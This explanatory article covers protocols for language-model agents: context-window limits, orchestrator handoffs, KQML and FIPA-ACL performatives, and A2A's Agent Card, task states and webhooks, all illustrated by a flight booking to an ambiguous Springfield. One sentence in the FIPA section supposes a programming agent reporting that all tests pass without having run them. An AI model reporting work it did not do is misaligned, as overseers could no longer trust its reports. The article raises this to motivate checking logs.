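# Communication protocols for networks of language-model agents

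## What agents send each other, and why the form of a message matters

A communication protocol is an agreed set of rules that set what a message may contain, how the sender arranges it, and when each side sends or acknowledges one. Computers have long relied on protocols, such as HTTP for the web. Since about 2023, developers have been writing them for language-model agents, which can work with ordinary English as well as fixed formats. Developers therefore have to choose how much of a message should follow a format that a program can check, and how much the sender can write in ordinary words.

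A language model takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools and a goal. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent receives a task, writes a plan, acts through a tool, reads the result, and repeats the process with a revised plan. To call a tool, the model writes a short piece of text that names the tool and the values to pass to it. The surrounding program then runs the tool and returns the output to the model.

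Models read and write text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, and developers usually measure cost in tokens too. The context window is the limit on how many tokens a model can take into account at once. Instructions, earlier messages and tool results all count toward it. Answers can also get worse as the window fills, according to *Building multi-agent systems*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

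### Dividing the work

The limited context window is one reason to split a job among several agents. Anthropic recommends starting with an arrangement in which one agent, the orchestrator, divides the task among subagents. Each subagent works in its own context window and reports back. In the company's example, a support agent has to look up a customer's order while it diagnoses a fault. If the support agent fetches the order history itself, more than 2,000 tokens of past purchases and shipping details stay in its window while it works on the fault. If a subagent fetches the history, the support agent receives a summary of 50 to 100 tokens.

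Using several agents saves space in one context window but usually takes more tokens overall. In Anthropic's tests, multi-agent systems typically used 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks, because the agents duplicate context, send each other coordinating messages and summarise their results. In one experiment with separate agents for planning, writing, testing and reviewing software, the agents spent more tokens on coordination than on the work itself. Summaries also leave things out, so each handoff, the point at which one agent passes work or information to another, can lose some detail. Anthropic compares this to the telephone game, in which a whispered sentence changes as it passes down a line of players.

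Anthropic's engineers, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, say an orchestrator's handoff message should give each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries. A lecturer at UT Austin teaches the same items as a "four-field contract" and includes a budget in the boundaries. The engineers learned this from failures in their research system, where early agents started 50 subagents for simple questions and distracted one another with constant updates. The team addressed such faults mainly by rewriting the agents' instructions.

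Messages between working agents can be much shorter. *Message your other Claude Code sessions*, part of Anthropic's documentation for its programming agent, Claude Code, gives an example in which one agent tells another that a change to the layout of a database has finished, and adds, "The new column is tenant_id, and rebasing on main is safe now." (Rebasing on main means moving one's own changes onto the latest shared version of the code.) The receiver gets this text, the sender's name and a reply address, but never the sender's conversation or files. The message doesn't identify the table that gained the column or the checks that showed rebasing was safe, so a receiver that needs either has to look for it or ask.

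### One request in three forms

Suppose that an orchestrator is planning a trip and wants a booking agent to buy a ticket. It can write a plain sentence:

> Book a flight from Chicago to Springfield on 12 March 2027 for at most $300, arriving before noon if possible.

It can also send the request as JSON, a text format that sets out data as named fields with values:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
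  "id": 41,
  "method": "book_flight",
  "params": {
    "from": "Chicago",
    "to": "Springfield",
    "date": "2027-03-12",
    "max_price_usd": 300,
    "arrive_before": "12:00"
  }
}
```

This version is a remote procedure call, in which one program sends a request to another, often on a different machine, to run a named function with certain values and send back the result. JSON-RPC is a standard way of writing such calls in JSON. The `id` lets the sender match the reply to the request.

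Or the orchestrator can mix the two:

```json
{
  "id": "msg-41",
  "sender": "trip-planner",
  "type": "request",
  "max_price_usd": 300,
  "content": "Book a flight from Chicago to Springfield on 12 March 2027, arriving before noon if possible. The client has a meeting at two."
}
```

Here the identifier, sender and type form the envelope, the fixed fields around a message. The other two fields hold the message's content, one as a number and one as free text.

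A program can check almost nothing in the plain sentence beyond its length. A model has to work out that the text is a request, that $300 is an upper limit, and that "if possible" makes the arrival time a preference. Current models do this well, but each reading uses tokens, and small changes in the wording of a prompt can produce entirely different outputs, as Sander and colleagues point out.

The remote procedure call allows much more checking. A developer can write a schema, a machine-checkable description of which fields a message must have and what each may hold. The schema for `book_flight` could require a destination, reject 30 February as a date, and reject "cheap" as a price. A program applies these rules the same way every time and uses no tokens. But a fixed format cannot express anything its designer did not foresee. In the example, the call turns the wish for a morning arrival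 into a requirement. A booking program would report failure if the only flight it found landed at 12:20, whereas a human assistant would have bought the ticket.

With the mixed form, a program can sort messages by sender and type, discard a duplicate by its identifier and refuse any fare above $300, while a model interprets the rest. Most designers use some version of this form, and all the agent-to-agent protocols that Sander and colleagues classified combine structured data with free text. But nothing keeps the two parts consistent. If the text said "up to $400", the message would still satisfy its schema, and the receiver would have to decide which figure to believe.

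A 2026 project applied the same idea. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how a team of agents wrote a computer-checked proof of the theorem in a little under two weeks, using about six billion output tokens. The system stored each intermediate theorem as a formal statement, which a proof checker could verify, and a plain-language description, which helped the agents find and reuse it.

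### Arrived, parsed, understood

*Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) divides a protocol's work into three layers. The communication layer, or transport, covers whether the message arrived. The syntactic layer covers whether the receiver can parse it, that is, split it into the parts the format prescribes. The semantic layer covers whether both sides interpret it the same way.

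If the orchestrator sends a request and receives no acknowledgement, either the request or the acknowledgement may have been lost. If only the acknowledgement was lost, sending the request again may cause the booking agent to buy a second ticket. A common remedy, which Yuan and colleagues also describe, is to resend a message until it has arrived at least once and have the receiver use an identifier to discard copies. Duplicates are harmless when an operation is idempotent, meaning that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once, as with cancelling a particular booking.

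The first two layers are easy to see in a working system. According to *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the documentation for an experimental feature in which several agents write to one another, each agent's mailbox is a JSON file. Claude Code reports a message as sent only after it has written the message to the recipient's file, which checks transport. When it reads the file, it removes any entries that do not match the message format and delivers the rest, which checks syntax. Neither check covers whether the recipient will understand the text as the sender meant it.

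The flight request shows how a message can pass two layers and fail the third. It arrives, and both JSON versions satisfy their schemas because "Springfield" is a valid string. But there is a Springfield in Illinois and another in Massachusetts. Yuan and colleagues use this case to contrast a human travel agent, who would ask which city the customer meant, with a protocol that has no mechanism for asking and leaves the booking agent to guess.

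A stricter schema would help a little. If the destination field accepted only airport codes, the orchestrator would have to pick one. But if the user had typed just "Springfield", the orchestrator would have to guess before sending the message, and a wrong airport code would still pass the check. The function's name can also be misread. The sender may take `book_flight` to mean holding a seat for a day, while the receiver charges a card. A schema constrains a function's inputs but cannot guarantee that both sides agree on what a booking involves. Most of the 18 protocols in the survey leave this problem to application developers.

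### Tools on one side, agents on the other

Two standards come up often in this field. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects AI applications to external systems such as databases, search engines and files. Agent2Agent (A2A) connects one agent to another so that the first can delegate work to the second. *A Survey of AI Agent Protocols* (Yang, Chai et al., 2025) likewise divides protocols into "context-oriented" and "inter-agent" types.

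*Introducing the Model Context Protocol* says Anthropic created MCP because every new data source needed its own custom connection. MCP messages follow JSON-RPC, like the second version of the flight request. This format suits tools because a developer knows their inputs in advance. The A2A project illustrates the difference between MCP and A2A with a car repair shop whose mechanics are agents. A mechanic uses MCP to run a diagnostic scanner, which needs only the vehicle's identifier, and A2A to ask a supplier's agent about a part. The shop manager also uses A2A to ask a customer about a rattling noise, in a conversation where each question depends on the last answer.

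A2A also assumes that the agent at the other end is opaque, meaning that the sender cannot see its tools, memory, model or plan (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). A2A and MCP work together. The supplier's agent, for example, may well use MCP to query its own stock. The Agentic AI Foundation has hosted both standards since August 2026. Their uses can overlap, and the A2A project accepts that an agent with a narrow, well-defined skill could offer it through MCP as if it were a tool.

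### When the reply comes, and who gets the message

An agent that sends a message can wait for the reply before continuing (a synchronous exchange) or keep working and handle the reply when it arrives (an asynchronous one). A2A allows both. By default, the call that sends a message returns only when the task has ended or the other agent needs something further, but the sender can set an option that makes the call return immediately. Ghumare considers the default sensible for an answer that takes five seconds but bad for a twenty-minute research job. When developers complain that their agents' calls time out, Ghumare suspects this default first.

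With asynchronous exchange, the sender doesn't have to wait for the recipient, but the recipient may read the message much later. A busy Claude Code agent, for example, reads incoming messages only between tool calls. If a tool runs for ten minutes, a message may wait that long, and its contents may no longer be true when the agent reads it.

The other choice is who talks to whom. In a hub arrangement, messages pass through one agent, usually the orchestrator, which keeps control in one place but makes that agent a bottleneck. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) gives the example of a code review in which the security subagent finds a flaw that matters to the architecture subagent. The orchestrator has to recognise the connection and pass the finding on, and after several such handoffs critical details often go missing.

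In a direct arrangement, agents write to each other by name. Messages don't have to pass through a hub, but there are more possible channels. Five agents need 4 channels if one of them is a hub, and 10 if every pair can talk. For a hundred agents, the figures are 99 and 4,950.

A broadcast sends the same message to everyone. Claude Code's agent teams have no single command for this, so an agent sends a separate message to each recipient. Other systems use a message bus, in which agents subscribe to topics and a router delivers the messages that match. New agents can then join without changes to existing connections, but Anthropic warns that the system fails silently if the router drops a message. Agents can also replace most messages by reading from and writing to a shared store.

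Anthropic advises starting with three to five teammates for most work, because each one adds to the coordination needed and the gains eventually shrink. But in November 2026 it reported that a much larger team, 1,000 agents with a shared database, had reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

Anyone who connects agents has to settle these questions of format, timing, order, ambiguity and growth, and even the trip to Springfield raises all of them. The designer decides which parts of the request go into fixed fields, and whether the orchestrator waits for the ticket or starts on the hotel. If the client changes the date while the first request is still in a queue, the correction has to take effect before the booking agent pays. The booking agent needs a rule for when to ask which Springfield the client means and when to go ahead, since each question uses tokens and adds delay. A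 scheme that works for one orchestrator and two subagents may send a hundred agents more messages than they can handle.

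## KQML and FIPA-ACL: messages with a formally defined meaning

In the 1990s, researchers tried to give agents' messages exact meanings. They started from speech act theory, which the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle developed in the 1950s and 1960s. Its central observation is that saying something can be a way of doing something. For example, when a judge with the power to marry a couple pronounces them married, the words create the marriage rather than report one that already exists.

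The same analysis works for everyday sentences. In his lecture slides *Service-Oriented Computing*, Munindar Singh (2018) rewrites "I'll pay you $5" as "I promise that I'll pay you $5". The longer version separates the act of promising from what is promised. Designers of agent languages call the label for the act a performative, and a program can read it without understanding the rest of the message.

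In 1979 Cohen and Perrault described speech acts the way planning programs describe physical actions, by the conditions that must hold beforehand and the effects that follow. In the version that Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) teach, a speaker can make a request only if it wants the action done, believes the hearer can do it, and believes that the hearer also believes it can. After the request, the hearer knows what the speaker wants but may still decline.

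### From KQML to FIPA

The Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML) was the first major agent language shared by several research projects. It came out of the Knowledge Sharing Effort, a programme sponsored by the US defence research agency DARPA. *Specification of the KQML Agent-Communication Language* (Finin, Weber and colleagues, 1993) defined about 40 performatives. KQML treats every agent as a store of beliefs and goals, however the agent is programmed, and messages refer to these stores. `tell` means that a sentence is in the sender's store, `ask-if` asks whether a sentence is in the receiver's, and `achieve` asks the receiver to make a sentence true in the world.

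Finin, Fritzson and colleagues (1994), in *KQML as an Agent Communication Language*, use a share price as an example:

```
(ask-one
  :receiver stock-server
  :language LPROLOG
  :ontology NYSE-TICKS
  :content (PRICE IBM ?price))
```

The content is a query for the value of `?price`. KQML software ignores the content and works from the performative and the other fields. If the sender wraps the same content in `stream-all` and then in `subscribe`, the query about one price becomes an ongoing request for every new price.

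A subscriber also has to learn when earlier information is no longer true. In an example from the 1993 draft, an agent reports a motor's torque as 12, withdraws the report with `untell`, and then reports 13. This was an early remedy for stale messages, which were true when sent but no longer are. It works only if the sender notices the change and the messages arrive in order. The KQML designers assumed reliable, ordered delivery.

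The KQML draft defined its performatives in English. Its designers called these definitions "often ambiguous and sometimes self-contradictory" and were working on a formal version. The draft also let each agent support a small subset of the performatives and add new ones. KQML soon split into dialects, and agents from different projects could not reliably interpret one another's messages.

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body founded in 1996, tried to prevent this by defining the meanings of messages in formal logic. FIPA (1996) called for proposals that October and planned to write its specifications during 1997. One answer, *Response to FIPA Call For Proposals*, proposed ARCOL, the message language of a cooperative dialogue system called ARTIMIS. ARCOL became the basis of FIPA's Agent Communication Language, FIPA-ACL, and the documents that define its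 messages became standards in December 2002.

### One message, field by field

In FIPA-ACL, the orchestrator's request for a flight to Springfield could look like this:

```
(request
  :sender (agent-identifier :name trip-planner)
  :receiver (set (agent-identifier :name booking-agent))
  :content
    "((action (agent-identifier :name booking-agent)
       (book-flight Chicago Springfield 20270312 300)))"
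  :language fipa-sl
  :ontology air-travel
  :protocol fipa-request
  :conversation-id trip-planner-7
  :reply-with msg-41)
```

The performative is `request`. FIPA (2002) made the performative the only compulsory field in its *ACL Message Structure Specification*, although it expected most messages to also have a sender, a receiver and content. A sender can leave out its name to stay anonymous. The receiver can be a set of agents, in which case the sender intends the message for each of them.

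`content` holds the requested action, and `language` specifies the notation, here FIPA's own logical language, SL. `ontology` specifies the agreed vocabulary that gives the symbols their meaning. This vocabulary would define a booking and establish that `book-flight` takes two cities, a date and a maximum price, in that order. FIPA left the interpretation of the content to the receiver and noted that the two sides might understand a referring expression differently. For example, they might take "Springfield" to mean different cities. An ontology could give the two Springfields separate names, but only if its designers had anticipated the ambiguity.

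The remaining fields place the message in a conversation. `protocol` names the expected sequence of messages, and `conversation-id` stays the same throughout the exchange so that an agent can keep several conversations apart. `reply-with` gives a label that the answer repeats in its `in-reply-to` field. FIPA made `protocol` optional, but advised that doing without a protocol was "an extremely ambitious undertaking", because each agent would then have to work out what to send next from the meanings of the messages alone.

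### What "inform" means

FIPA gave each performative a formal definition in its *Communicative Act Library Specification*. For `inform`, FIPA (2002) wrote:

```
<i, inform(j, φ)>
  FP: Bᵢφ ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼφ ∨ Uifⱼφ)
  RE: Bⱼφ
```

Here i is the sender, j the receiver and φ (phi) a statement. ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not". Bᵢφ means i believes φ. Bifⱼφ means j believes either φ or its opposite, and Uifⱼφ means j is unsure but thinks one of the two is more likely. FP are the feasibility preconditions, which must hold before the sender can perform the act. RE is the rational effect, the result that gives the sender a reason to perform the act.

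In words, i may inform j of φ if i believes φ and does not believe that j already has a view on the matter. The aim is for j to believe φ. For example, a booking agent that informs the trip planner that a flight is full must believe this, but it need not first find out what the planner thinks. It should instead use `disconfirm` if it knows that the planner wrongly believes there are seats left, or `confirm` if it knows that the planner is unsure. On receiving an `inform`, the planner may conclude that the booking agent believes the flight is full and wants the planner to believe it too. Whether the planner comes to believe it depends on how much it trusts the booking agent.

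The definitions can have awkward results. People often close a deal by repeating its terms ("so the fare is $280"), but an agent that did this with `inform` would break the rule for that message, because it knows the other side already believes the statement. The name `cancel` can also mislead developers, because the message only tells the receiver that the sender no longer intends the receiver to perform the action. To stop a booking, the planner would have to request that the agent stop, and the agent could ignore the request.

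### The contract net

FIPA also published ready-made sequences of messages. One of them, the contract net, shares out tasks by inviting bids. Smith and Davis had developed the original, and FIPA (2002) added messages for rejecting and confirming bids in its *Contract Net Interaction Protocol Specification*. If the trip planner wanted bids from five booking agents, the exchange might go as follows:

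1. The planner sends each agent a call for proposals (`cfp`), which describes the task and any conditions. Its `reply-by` field sets a deadline.
2. Three agents answer with `propose`, each naming a fare. One answers with `refuse`, and one sends nothing.
3. After the deadline, the planner compares the bids. It sends `accept-proposal` to the agent with the best offer and `reject-proposal` to the other two bidders.
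4. The winning agent, whose bid is binding, books the ticket and reports the result with `inform`. If it can't complete the booking, it sends `failure`.

The deadline keeps the planner from waiting forever for the silent agent, and if that agent bids late, the planner rejects the bid automatically. This exchange takes 13 messages, where a plain request and its result would take two, but it lets the planner compare offers before committing to one. The formal definition of `cfp` covers only proposals with one open value, such as the price, so FIPA's logic does not cover bids that trade a lower fare against a later arrival.

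A program can check the order of these messages without interpreting their content. JADE, a Java platform for building FIPA agents, does this in *ContractNetInitiator*, the code for the agent that invites the bids. Any message that breaks the sequence goes to a special handler. But JADE did not explicitly take account of FIPA-ACL's semantics, according to its guide to an add-on meant to fill that gap. Developers who used JADE without the add-on got FIPA's message formats and sequences, but not the logic that was supposed to define what the messages meant.

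### A reply for messages that make no sense

KQML had two replies for a message that an agent could not answer. An `error` reply meant that the agent could not understand the message or considered it malformed, and `sorry` meant that it understood but had nothing more to offer. FIPA made `not-understood` the only performative that every compliant agent had to implement.

A `not-understood` reply contains the message that the agent did not understand and a reason. In FIPA's example, an agent receives a query that refers to an ontology called `www` and replies that it does not know this ontology. The original sender also learns from the reply that the receiver has not acted on the message, so it can correct the message without having to account for a half-finished action. FIPA conceded that the sender might not understand the reason either.

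An agent may send `not-understood` at any point in an exchange. The reply can end the whole exchange and cancel any commitments the agents made in it, though FIPA noted that this might not suit a contract net in which other bidders are still at work.

`not-understood` helps only when the receiver detects that it has failed to understand. A booking agent that assumes one of the Springfields has no reason to send it. An agent that detects the ambiguity could ask which Springfield is meant using FIPA-ACL's `query-ref` performative, but the standard sequence for requests does not include it. In that sequence, the booking agent can only agree, refuse, report a result or a failure, or say that it has not understood. FIPA described the sequence as a simple pattern that developers would almost certainly have to extend.

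### Beliefs that nobody can check

Munindar Singh objected to FIPA-ACL's use of mental states, such as belief, to define messages. He argued that a standard is useful only if someone can test whether an agent complies with it. To test an `inform`, an outsider would have to know whether the sender believed the statement, which the messages don't show. Access to the agent's program may not help, because many agents have no list of beliefs, and even two agents with identical lists may behave differently if the rest of their code differs.

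FIPA didn't require developers to build agents around explicit beliefs. Goals and intentions could be implicit in the assumptions of a simple Java program. This made the standard easier to adopt, but it also strengthens Singh's objection, since a developer could attribute almost any belief to the program and call it compliant. FIPA admitted that it had not worked out how to test whether an agent conformed to the formal model. It also left insincere agents out of scope, which was a large omission because agents were meant to use the language to bargain over prices.

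Singh proposed defining messages by the public commitments they create. A commitment has a debtor, a creditor, a condition and a promised result. For example, a booking agent that offers a planner a ticket for $280 commits to issuing the ticket if the planner pays. An auditor with the message log and the payment records can check whether the agent kept the commitment, regardless of what the agent believed.

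By 2011 much of the field shared this view. *Research Directions in Agent Communication* (Chopra, Artikis et al., 2011) sets out the positions of nine researchers, including Singh. They agreed that FIPA's semantics did not suit open systems, in which independent parties build the agents, and that meaning in such systems should rest on social concepts. They disagreed about whether commitments alone were enough, and Jones and Artikis thought they were not. Chopra pointed out that with asynchronous messages, two agents may disagree about whether a commitment exists. If a customer's acceptance crosses a merchant's withdrawal, the customer may believe it has a deal while the merchant believes it withdrew in time. A public log settles such a dispute only if the parties have a rule for which message counts first.

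### Vocabularies and the end of FIPA

Even a perfect definition of `request` would not have covered the meaning of `book-flight`. Agents needed an ontology for that, and Finin and colleagues already expected in 1994 that there would be many. Specialists in each field had to agree on the terms, write them down formally and keep them up to date. Agents with different ontologies then needed translators. Connecting ten vocabularies directly would take 45 two-way translators, although a common intermediate vocabulary would reduce the number. The Air Force Research Laboratory (1998) reported that a project that contributed to KQML had to develop software for "ontological translation".

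FIPA's members included IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Fujitsu, and it had 56 members in 2002. Several agent platforms adopted its language, but it never gained the commercial support its founders had hoped for. FIPA dissolved in 2005, and a standards committee of the IEEE, the engineers' association, took its place. It is hard to say how much each weakness limited the language's commercial use. A company considering FIPA-ACL would have needed an ontology for its business, and would have had no test to show that a supplier's agents used the language correctly. Singh came to think that researchers should give up on a general-purpose agent language and let each community develop its own standards.

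### What language models change

Some of this work now looks unnecessary. A language model can usually tell that "fare", "ticket price" and `max_price_usd` mean much the same thing, even without an ontology that links them. Two agents can therefore often work together the first time they connect, even if their developers have never spoken. Some systems also let agents agree on a format while they run. This removes much of the effort of establishing a shared vocabulary, which was a serious obstacle for KQML and FIPA-ACL.

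Agents still need identifiers, deadlines and rules about when an offer becomes binding. A2A, for example, puts its free text inside a fixed structure.

Checking whether a sender means what it says has, if anything, become harder. Some 1990s agents kept an explicit list of their beliefs, which a developer could inspect. A language model has no such list, and researchers disagree about whether it has beliefs at all. If a programming agent writes that all the tests pass, it may have run them, or it may have produced the sentence because reports on finished work usually contain one like it. Following Singh's advice, the receiver can check the test log instead of trying to work out what the agent believed.

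Checking that the receiver understood a message also remains difficult. In FIPA's request sequence, an agent that sends `agree` repeats the action it is agreeing to, so the sender can compare the two versions. A program can compare them if both are in a formal language, but comparing free text takes a model that can judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. Neither comparison would catch the mistake about the flight if the booking agent only repeated "Springfield", so the reply has to include something that depends on the agent's own interpretation. If the agent answered that it was about to book a flight to SPI, the code for the airport in Springfield, Illinois, the planner could correct the mistake before the agent paid.

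## Agent2Agent (A2A): a fixed structure around free text

A2A defines much less than FIPA-ACL, which was intended to define what each message meant. A2A's rules cover how an agent describes itself, how another agent hands it a job, and how the two track that job until it ends. The request itself is usually in ordinary language, and a model has to interpret it.

Google published A2A in April 2025 and handed it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, that June. In August 2025 IBM merged its own Agent Communication Protocol into A2A. According to Ghumare, the project froze version 1.0 on 12 March 2026. In November 2026, *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) listed 1.0.1 as the stable version and 1.1 as a release candidate, a version in final testing.

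In A2A, the client is the agent that requests a task, and the remote agent is the one that does it. For the flight to Springfield, the trip planner is the client and the booking agent is the remote agent.

### The Agent Card

Before it sends anything, the planner reads the booking agent's Agent Card. This is a JSON file that describes the agent, normally at the path `/.well-known/agent-card.json` on the agent's own domain. A shortened card might look like this, with ADDRESS in place of a real web address:

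```json
{
  "name": "Booking Agent",
  "description": "Searches for flights and buys tickets.",
  "version": "1.0.0",
  "supportedInterfaces": [
    {
      "url": "ADDRESS",
      "protocolBinding": "JSONRPC",
      "protocolVersion": "1.0"
    }
  ],
  "capabilities": { "streaming": true, "pushNotifications": false },
  "skills": [
    {
      "id": "book-flight",
      "name": "Book a flight",
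      "description": "Finds and buys a ticket within a price limit.",
      "tags": ["travel"],
      "examples": ["Get me to Denver on Friday for under $200"]
    }
  ]
}
```

Programs can use the first half of the card without a model. `supportedInterfaces` lists the ways to reach the agent in order of preference, and the client takes the first one it can use. A2A messages can travel as JSON-RPC, as plain HTTP requests with JSON, or over gRPC, a more compact system for remote procedure calls. All three must offer the same functions. The `capabilities` field shows which features the agent supports. This card does not offer push notifications, so a client that tries to set one up gets an error with a standard name.

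The skills, by contrast, consist of names, tags, descriptions and sample requests, all in the developer's own words. FIPA would have needed an ontology to define `book-flight`, but A2A has none. Ghumare points out that matching a job to an agent therefore takes either a model or a handwritten routing table. The card's top-level description is also free text, and Google Cloud's field reference, *Package lf.a2a.v1*, marks it as required.

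A2A also has no standard directory of agents. The planner must already know the booking agent's domain or find it in a catalogue that somebody maintains.

### Booking the flight

The planner opens with a call to `SendMessage`:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "method": "SendMessage",
  "params": {
    "message": {
      "role": "ROLE_USER",
      "messageId": "msg-41",
      "parts": [
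        { "text": "Book a flight from Chicago to Springfield on 12 March 2027, arriving before noon if possible." },
        { "data": { "max_price_usd": 300 } }
      ]
    }
  }
}
```

A message consists of parts, and each part holds text, raw bytes, a link to a file, or structured data. Here the planner puts the price limit in a data part so that a program can read it. A2A fixes the names `text` and `data` but not `max_price_usd`. If the booking agent's developer expected a field called `budget`, the message would still be valid, but the agent would apply the limit only if its model recognized it.

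The message has no performative either. `ROLE_USER` shows that it comes from the client's side, and the booking agent's model has to infer from the text that it is a request to buy a ticket and not a question about fares.

The booking agent can answer with a single message, which suits a quick question, or create a task, which is a piece of work with its own identifier and a state that changes over time. In this case it creates a task, finds two Springfields and asks:

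```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "result": {
    "task": {
      "id": "task-7",
      "contextId": "ctx-3",
      "status": {
        "state": "TASK_STATE_INPUT_REQUIRED",
        "message": {
          "role": "ROLE_AGENT",
          "messageId": "msg-b1",
          "parts": [
            { "text": "Do you mean Springfield in Illinois or in Massachusetts?" }
          ]
        }
      }
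    }
  }
}
```

The planner's software can tell from `TASK_STATE_INPUT_REQUIRED`, without using a model, that the job has paused and that the planner must respond. It probably needs a model or a person to write the response. FIPA's standard sequence for requests had no step for pausing to ask the requester for input.

A2A cannot make the booking agent notice the ambiguity. If the agent's model assumes Illinois, the agent completes the task without asking, and every message conforms to the standard. *AgentAsk* addresses the separate problem of whether an agent should ask. The agent might also put its question in a plain message without creating a task. Ghumare warns that a client has to treat such a message as a complete answer, so the planner's software would record the exchange as finished until a model read the text and found the question.

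The planner replies with another `SendMessage` call, which contains this message:

```json
{
  "role": "ROLE_USER",
  "messageId": "msg-42",
  "taskId": "task-7",
  "contextId": "ctx-3",
  "parts": [{ "text": "Illinois." }]
}
```

The message "Illinois." would make no sense without the task identifier, which ties it to the question. Only the remote agent can create task identifiers, and it must reject a message whose task and context do not match. *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* allows but does not require an agent to use the context identifier to keep the conversation's history for its model. A badly built agent could therefore find the right task but give its model only the word "Illinois." without the question it answers.

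The booking agent buys the ticket and returns the finished task:

```json
{
  "id": "task-7",
  "contextId": "ctx-3",
  "status": { "state": "TASK_STATE_COMPLETED" },
  "artifacts": [
    {
      "artifactId": "ticket-1",
      "parts": [
        { "text": "Booked: Chicago to Springfield, Illinois, landing at 11:20." },
        { "data": { "airport": "SPI", "price_usd": 280 } }
      ]
    }
  ]
}
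```

In A2A, an artifact is anything a task produces, such as a document, an image or, here, the details of a ticket. Artifacts consist of the same kinds of parts as messages. The context identifier remains usable after the task ends, so if the planner now asks for a hotel and includes `ctx-3`, the booking agent can treat the new task as part of the same trip and take the dates from the first task.

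The booking agent sets `TASK_STATE_COMPLETED` when it judges that it has finished, so a planner has to check the ticket to be sure, much as Singh would have advised. If the planner finds a mistake, it can't reopen the task, because a completed task accepts no further messages. It has to start a new task that refers back to `task-7`.

### How a task can stop

A task begins as `SUBMITTED` and then becomes `WORKING`. It can end as `COMPLETED`, `FAILED`, `CANCELED` or `REJECTED`. (The full names begin with `TASK_STATE_`.) Some of these states resemble FIPA's performatives. For example, `REJECTED` means much the same as `refuse`. But the states describe the job rather than anyone's beliefs, so a developer can check from a log that an agent used them in a permitted order.

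Besides `INPUT_REQUIRED`, a task has one other paused state, `AUTH_REQUIRED`. A booking agent that needs approval before it charges a card can set the task to this state and explain why. If the planner is working for another agent, it can pause its own task in the same way and pass the request up to that agent. Ghumare explains that passwords and similar credentials should be sent outside this chain, because every agent in it could read them. Changing the state does not authorise anything, so the booking agent must still wait for approval.

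The client can ask to cancel a task any time before it ends, but the remote agent only has to try to cancel it. If the client's plans change while the booking agent is paying, the request may arrive too late. Cancellation is idempotent, so the client can safely send the request twice.

`SendMessage` has no such guarantee. The specification allows an agent to detect duplicates by their `messageId` but does not require it to. If the connection drops before the planner learns the task's identifier, resending the request may cause the agent to buy a second ticket. It is safer to call `ListTasks`, introduced in version 1.0, and look for a task that the agent has updated since the request was sent.

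### Four ways to get the result

| Method | How the client learns the result | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking reply | It keeps the `SendMessage` call open until the task ends or pauses | Nothing between the two agents closes the connection |
| Polling | It calls `GetTask` at intervals | The client has the task's identifier, and the remote agent still has the task |
| Stream | The remote agent sends each change over an open connection | The agent supports streaming, and the connection stays up |
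| Webhook | The remote agent sends each change to an address that the client has registered | The agent supports push notifications and can reach that address |

The blocking reply is the simplest, and it suits the Springfield question well. When the booking agent pauses to ask it, the wait ends and the question comes back as the reply to the original call. Blocking fails on long jobs, because programs between the two agents often close a connection that has been silent for a minute or so. The specification is also inconsistent about whether blocking is the default. One passage requires `SendMessage` to return immediately, and another requires it to wait unless the client sets `returnImmediately` to true. A developer whose program cannot wait can avoid the ambiguity by setting that option.

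Polling works almost anywhere, including behind a firewall that blocks incoming connections. But a client that polls every ten seconds during a twenty-minute job makes about 120 requests, and nearly all of them show no change. Polling also fails if the remote agent loses its record of the task. The sample code in A2A's Python toolkit keeps tasks in memory, so a restart erases them. Ghumare advises developers to use a database for anything that customers depend on.

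A stream delivers changes as they happen, and the agent must send them in order. If the connection breaks, the client can call `SubscribeToTask`, which first returns the task's current state. But if the task finished during the break, that call returns an error, and the client has to fetch the result with `GetTask`.

Long results can also arrive in pieces. The first piece creates the artifact and each later piece extends it. This fails if the software has no record of the artifact when a later piece arrives. In November 2025, before version 1.0, Aradhyula (2025), in *ADR*, traced frequent warnings to this fault in a system where one agent forwarded another's output. The software ignored the pieces it could not match to an artifact.

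With a webhook, the client does not have to hold a connection open or poll for updates. But it needs an address that the remote agent can reach, which rules out a planner that runs on someone's laptop. The remote agent should also refuse to call addresses on private networks. Otherwise an attacker could register such an address and use the agent to send requests to machines that outsiders cannot reach. The same notification may arrive more than once, so the client has to handle repeats safely. If the remote agent keeps the registration only in memory and restarts during a long job, the notification never comes.

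Clients can combine these methods. A planner might register a webhook to be notified when the task ends, then call `GetTask` for the full result.

### What version 1.0 broke

Version 1.0 changed the messages enough that software written for the previous version, 0.3, cannot read them. In 0.3, the news that a task had paused looked roughly like this:

```json
{
  "kind": "status-update",
  "taskId": "task-7",
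  "contextId": "ctx-3",
  "status": { "state": "input-required" }
}
```

In 1.0 it looks like this:

```json
{
  "statusUpdate": {
    "taskId": "task-7",
    "contextId": "ctx-3",
    "status": { "state": "TASK_STATE_INPUT_REQUIRED" }
  }
}
```

An old program reads the `kind` field to identify what it has received. Version 1.0 has no such field and uses the name of the outer field instead. The state also has a new name, which an old program would not recognise even if it could identify the message. The project removed `kind` because it made a single Protocol Buffers file the authority for every message format, and Protocol Buffers, Google's notation for describing data, distinguishes kinds of message by the name of the outer field.

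The method `message/send` also became `SendMessage`, and the list of interfaces replaced the card's single address. Servers became stricter too. Under 0.3, the server let an agent send a quick message and then follow it with updates about a task. Under 1.0, the server returns an error, which shows up only when the agent runs. Ghumare calls this the most common thing to break when developers move their agents to the new version.

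A client states its A2A version in an `A2A-Version` header with every request. An agent must return a `VersionNotSupportedError` if it does not support that version, and must treat a missing header as 0.3. A request without the header can therefore fail even when the client and agent both support 1.0.

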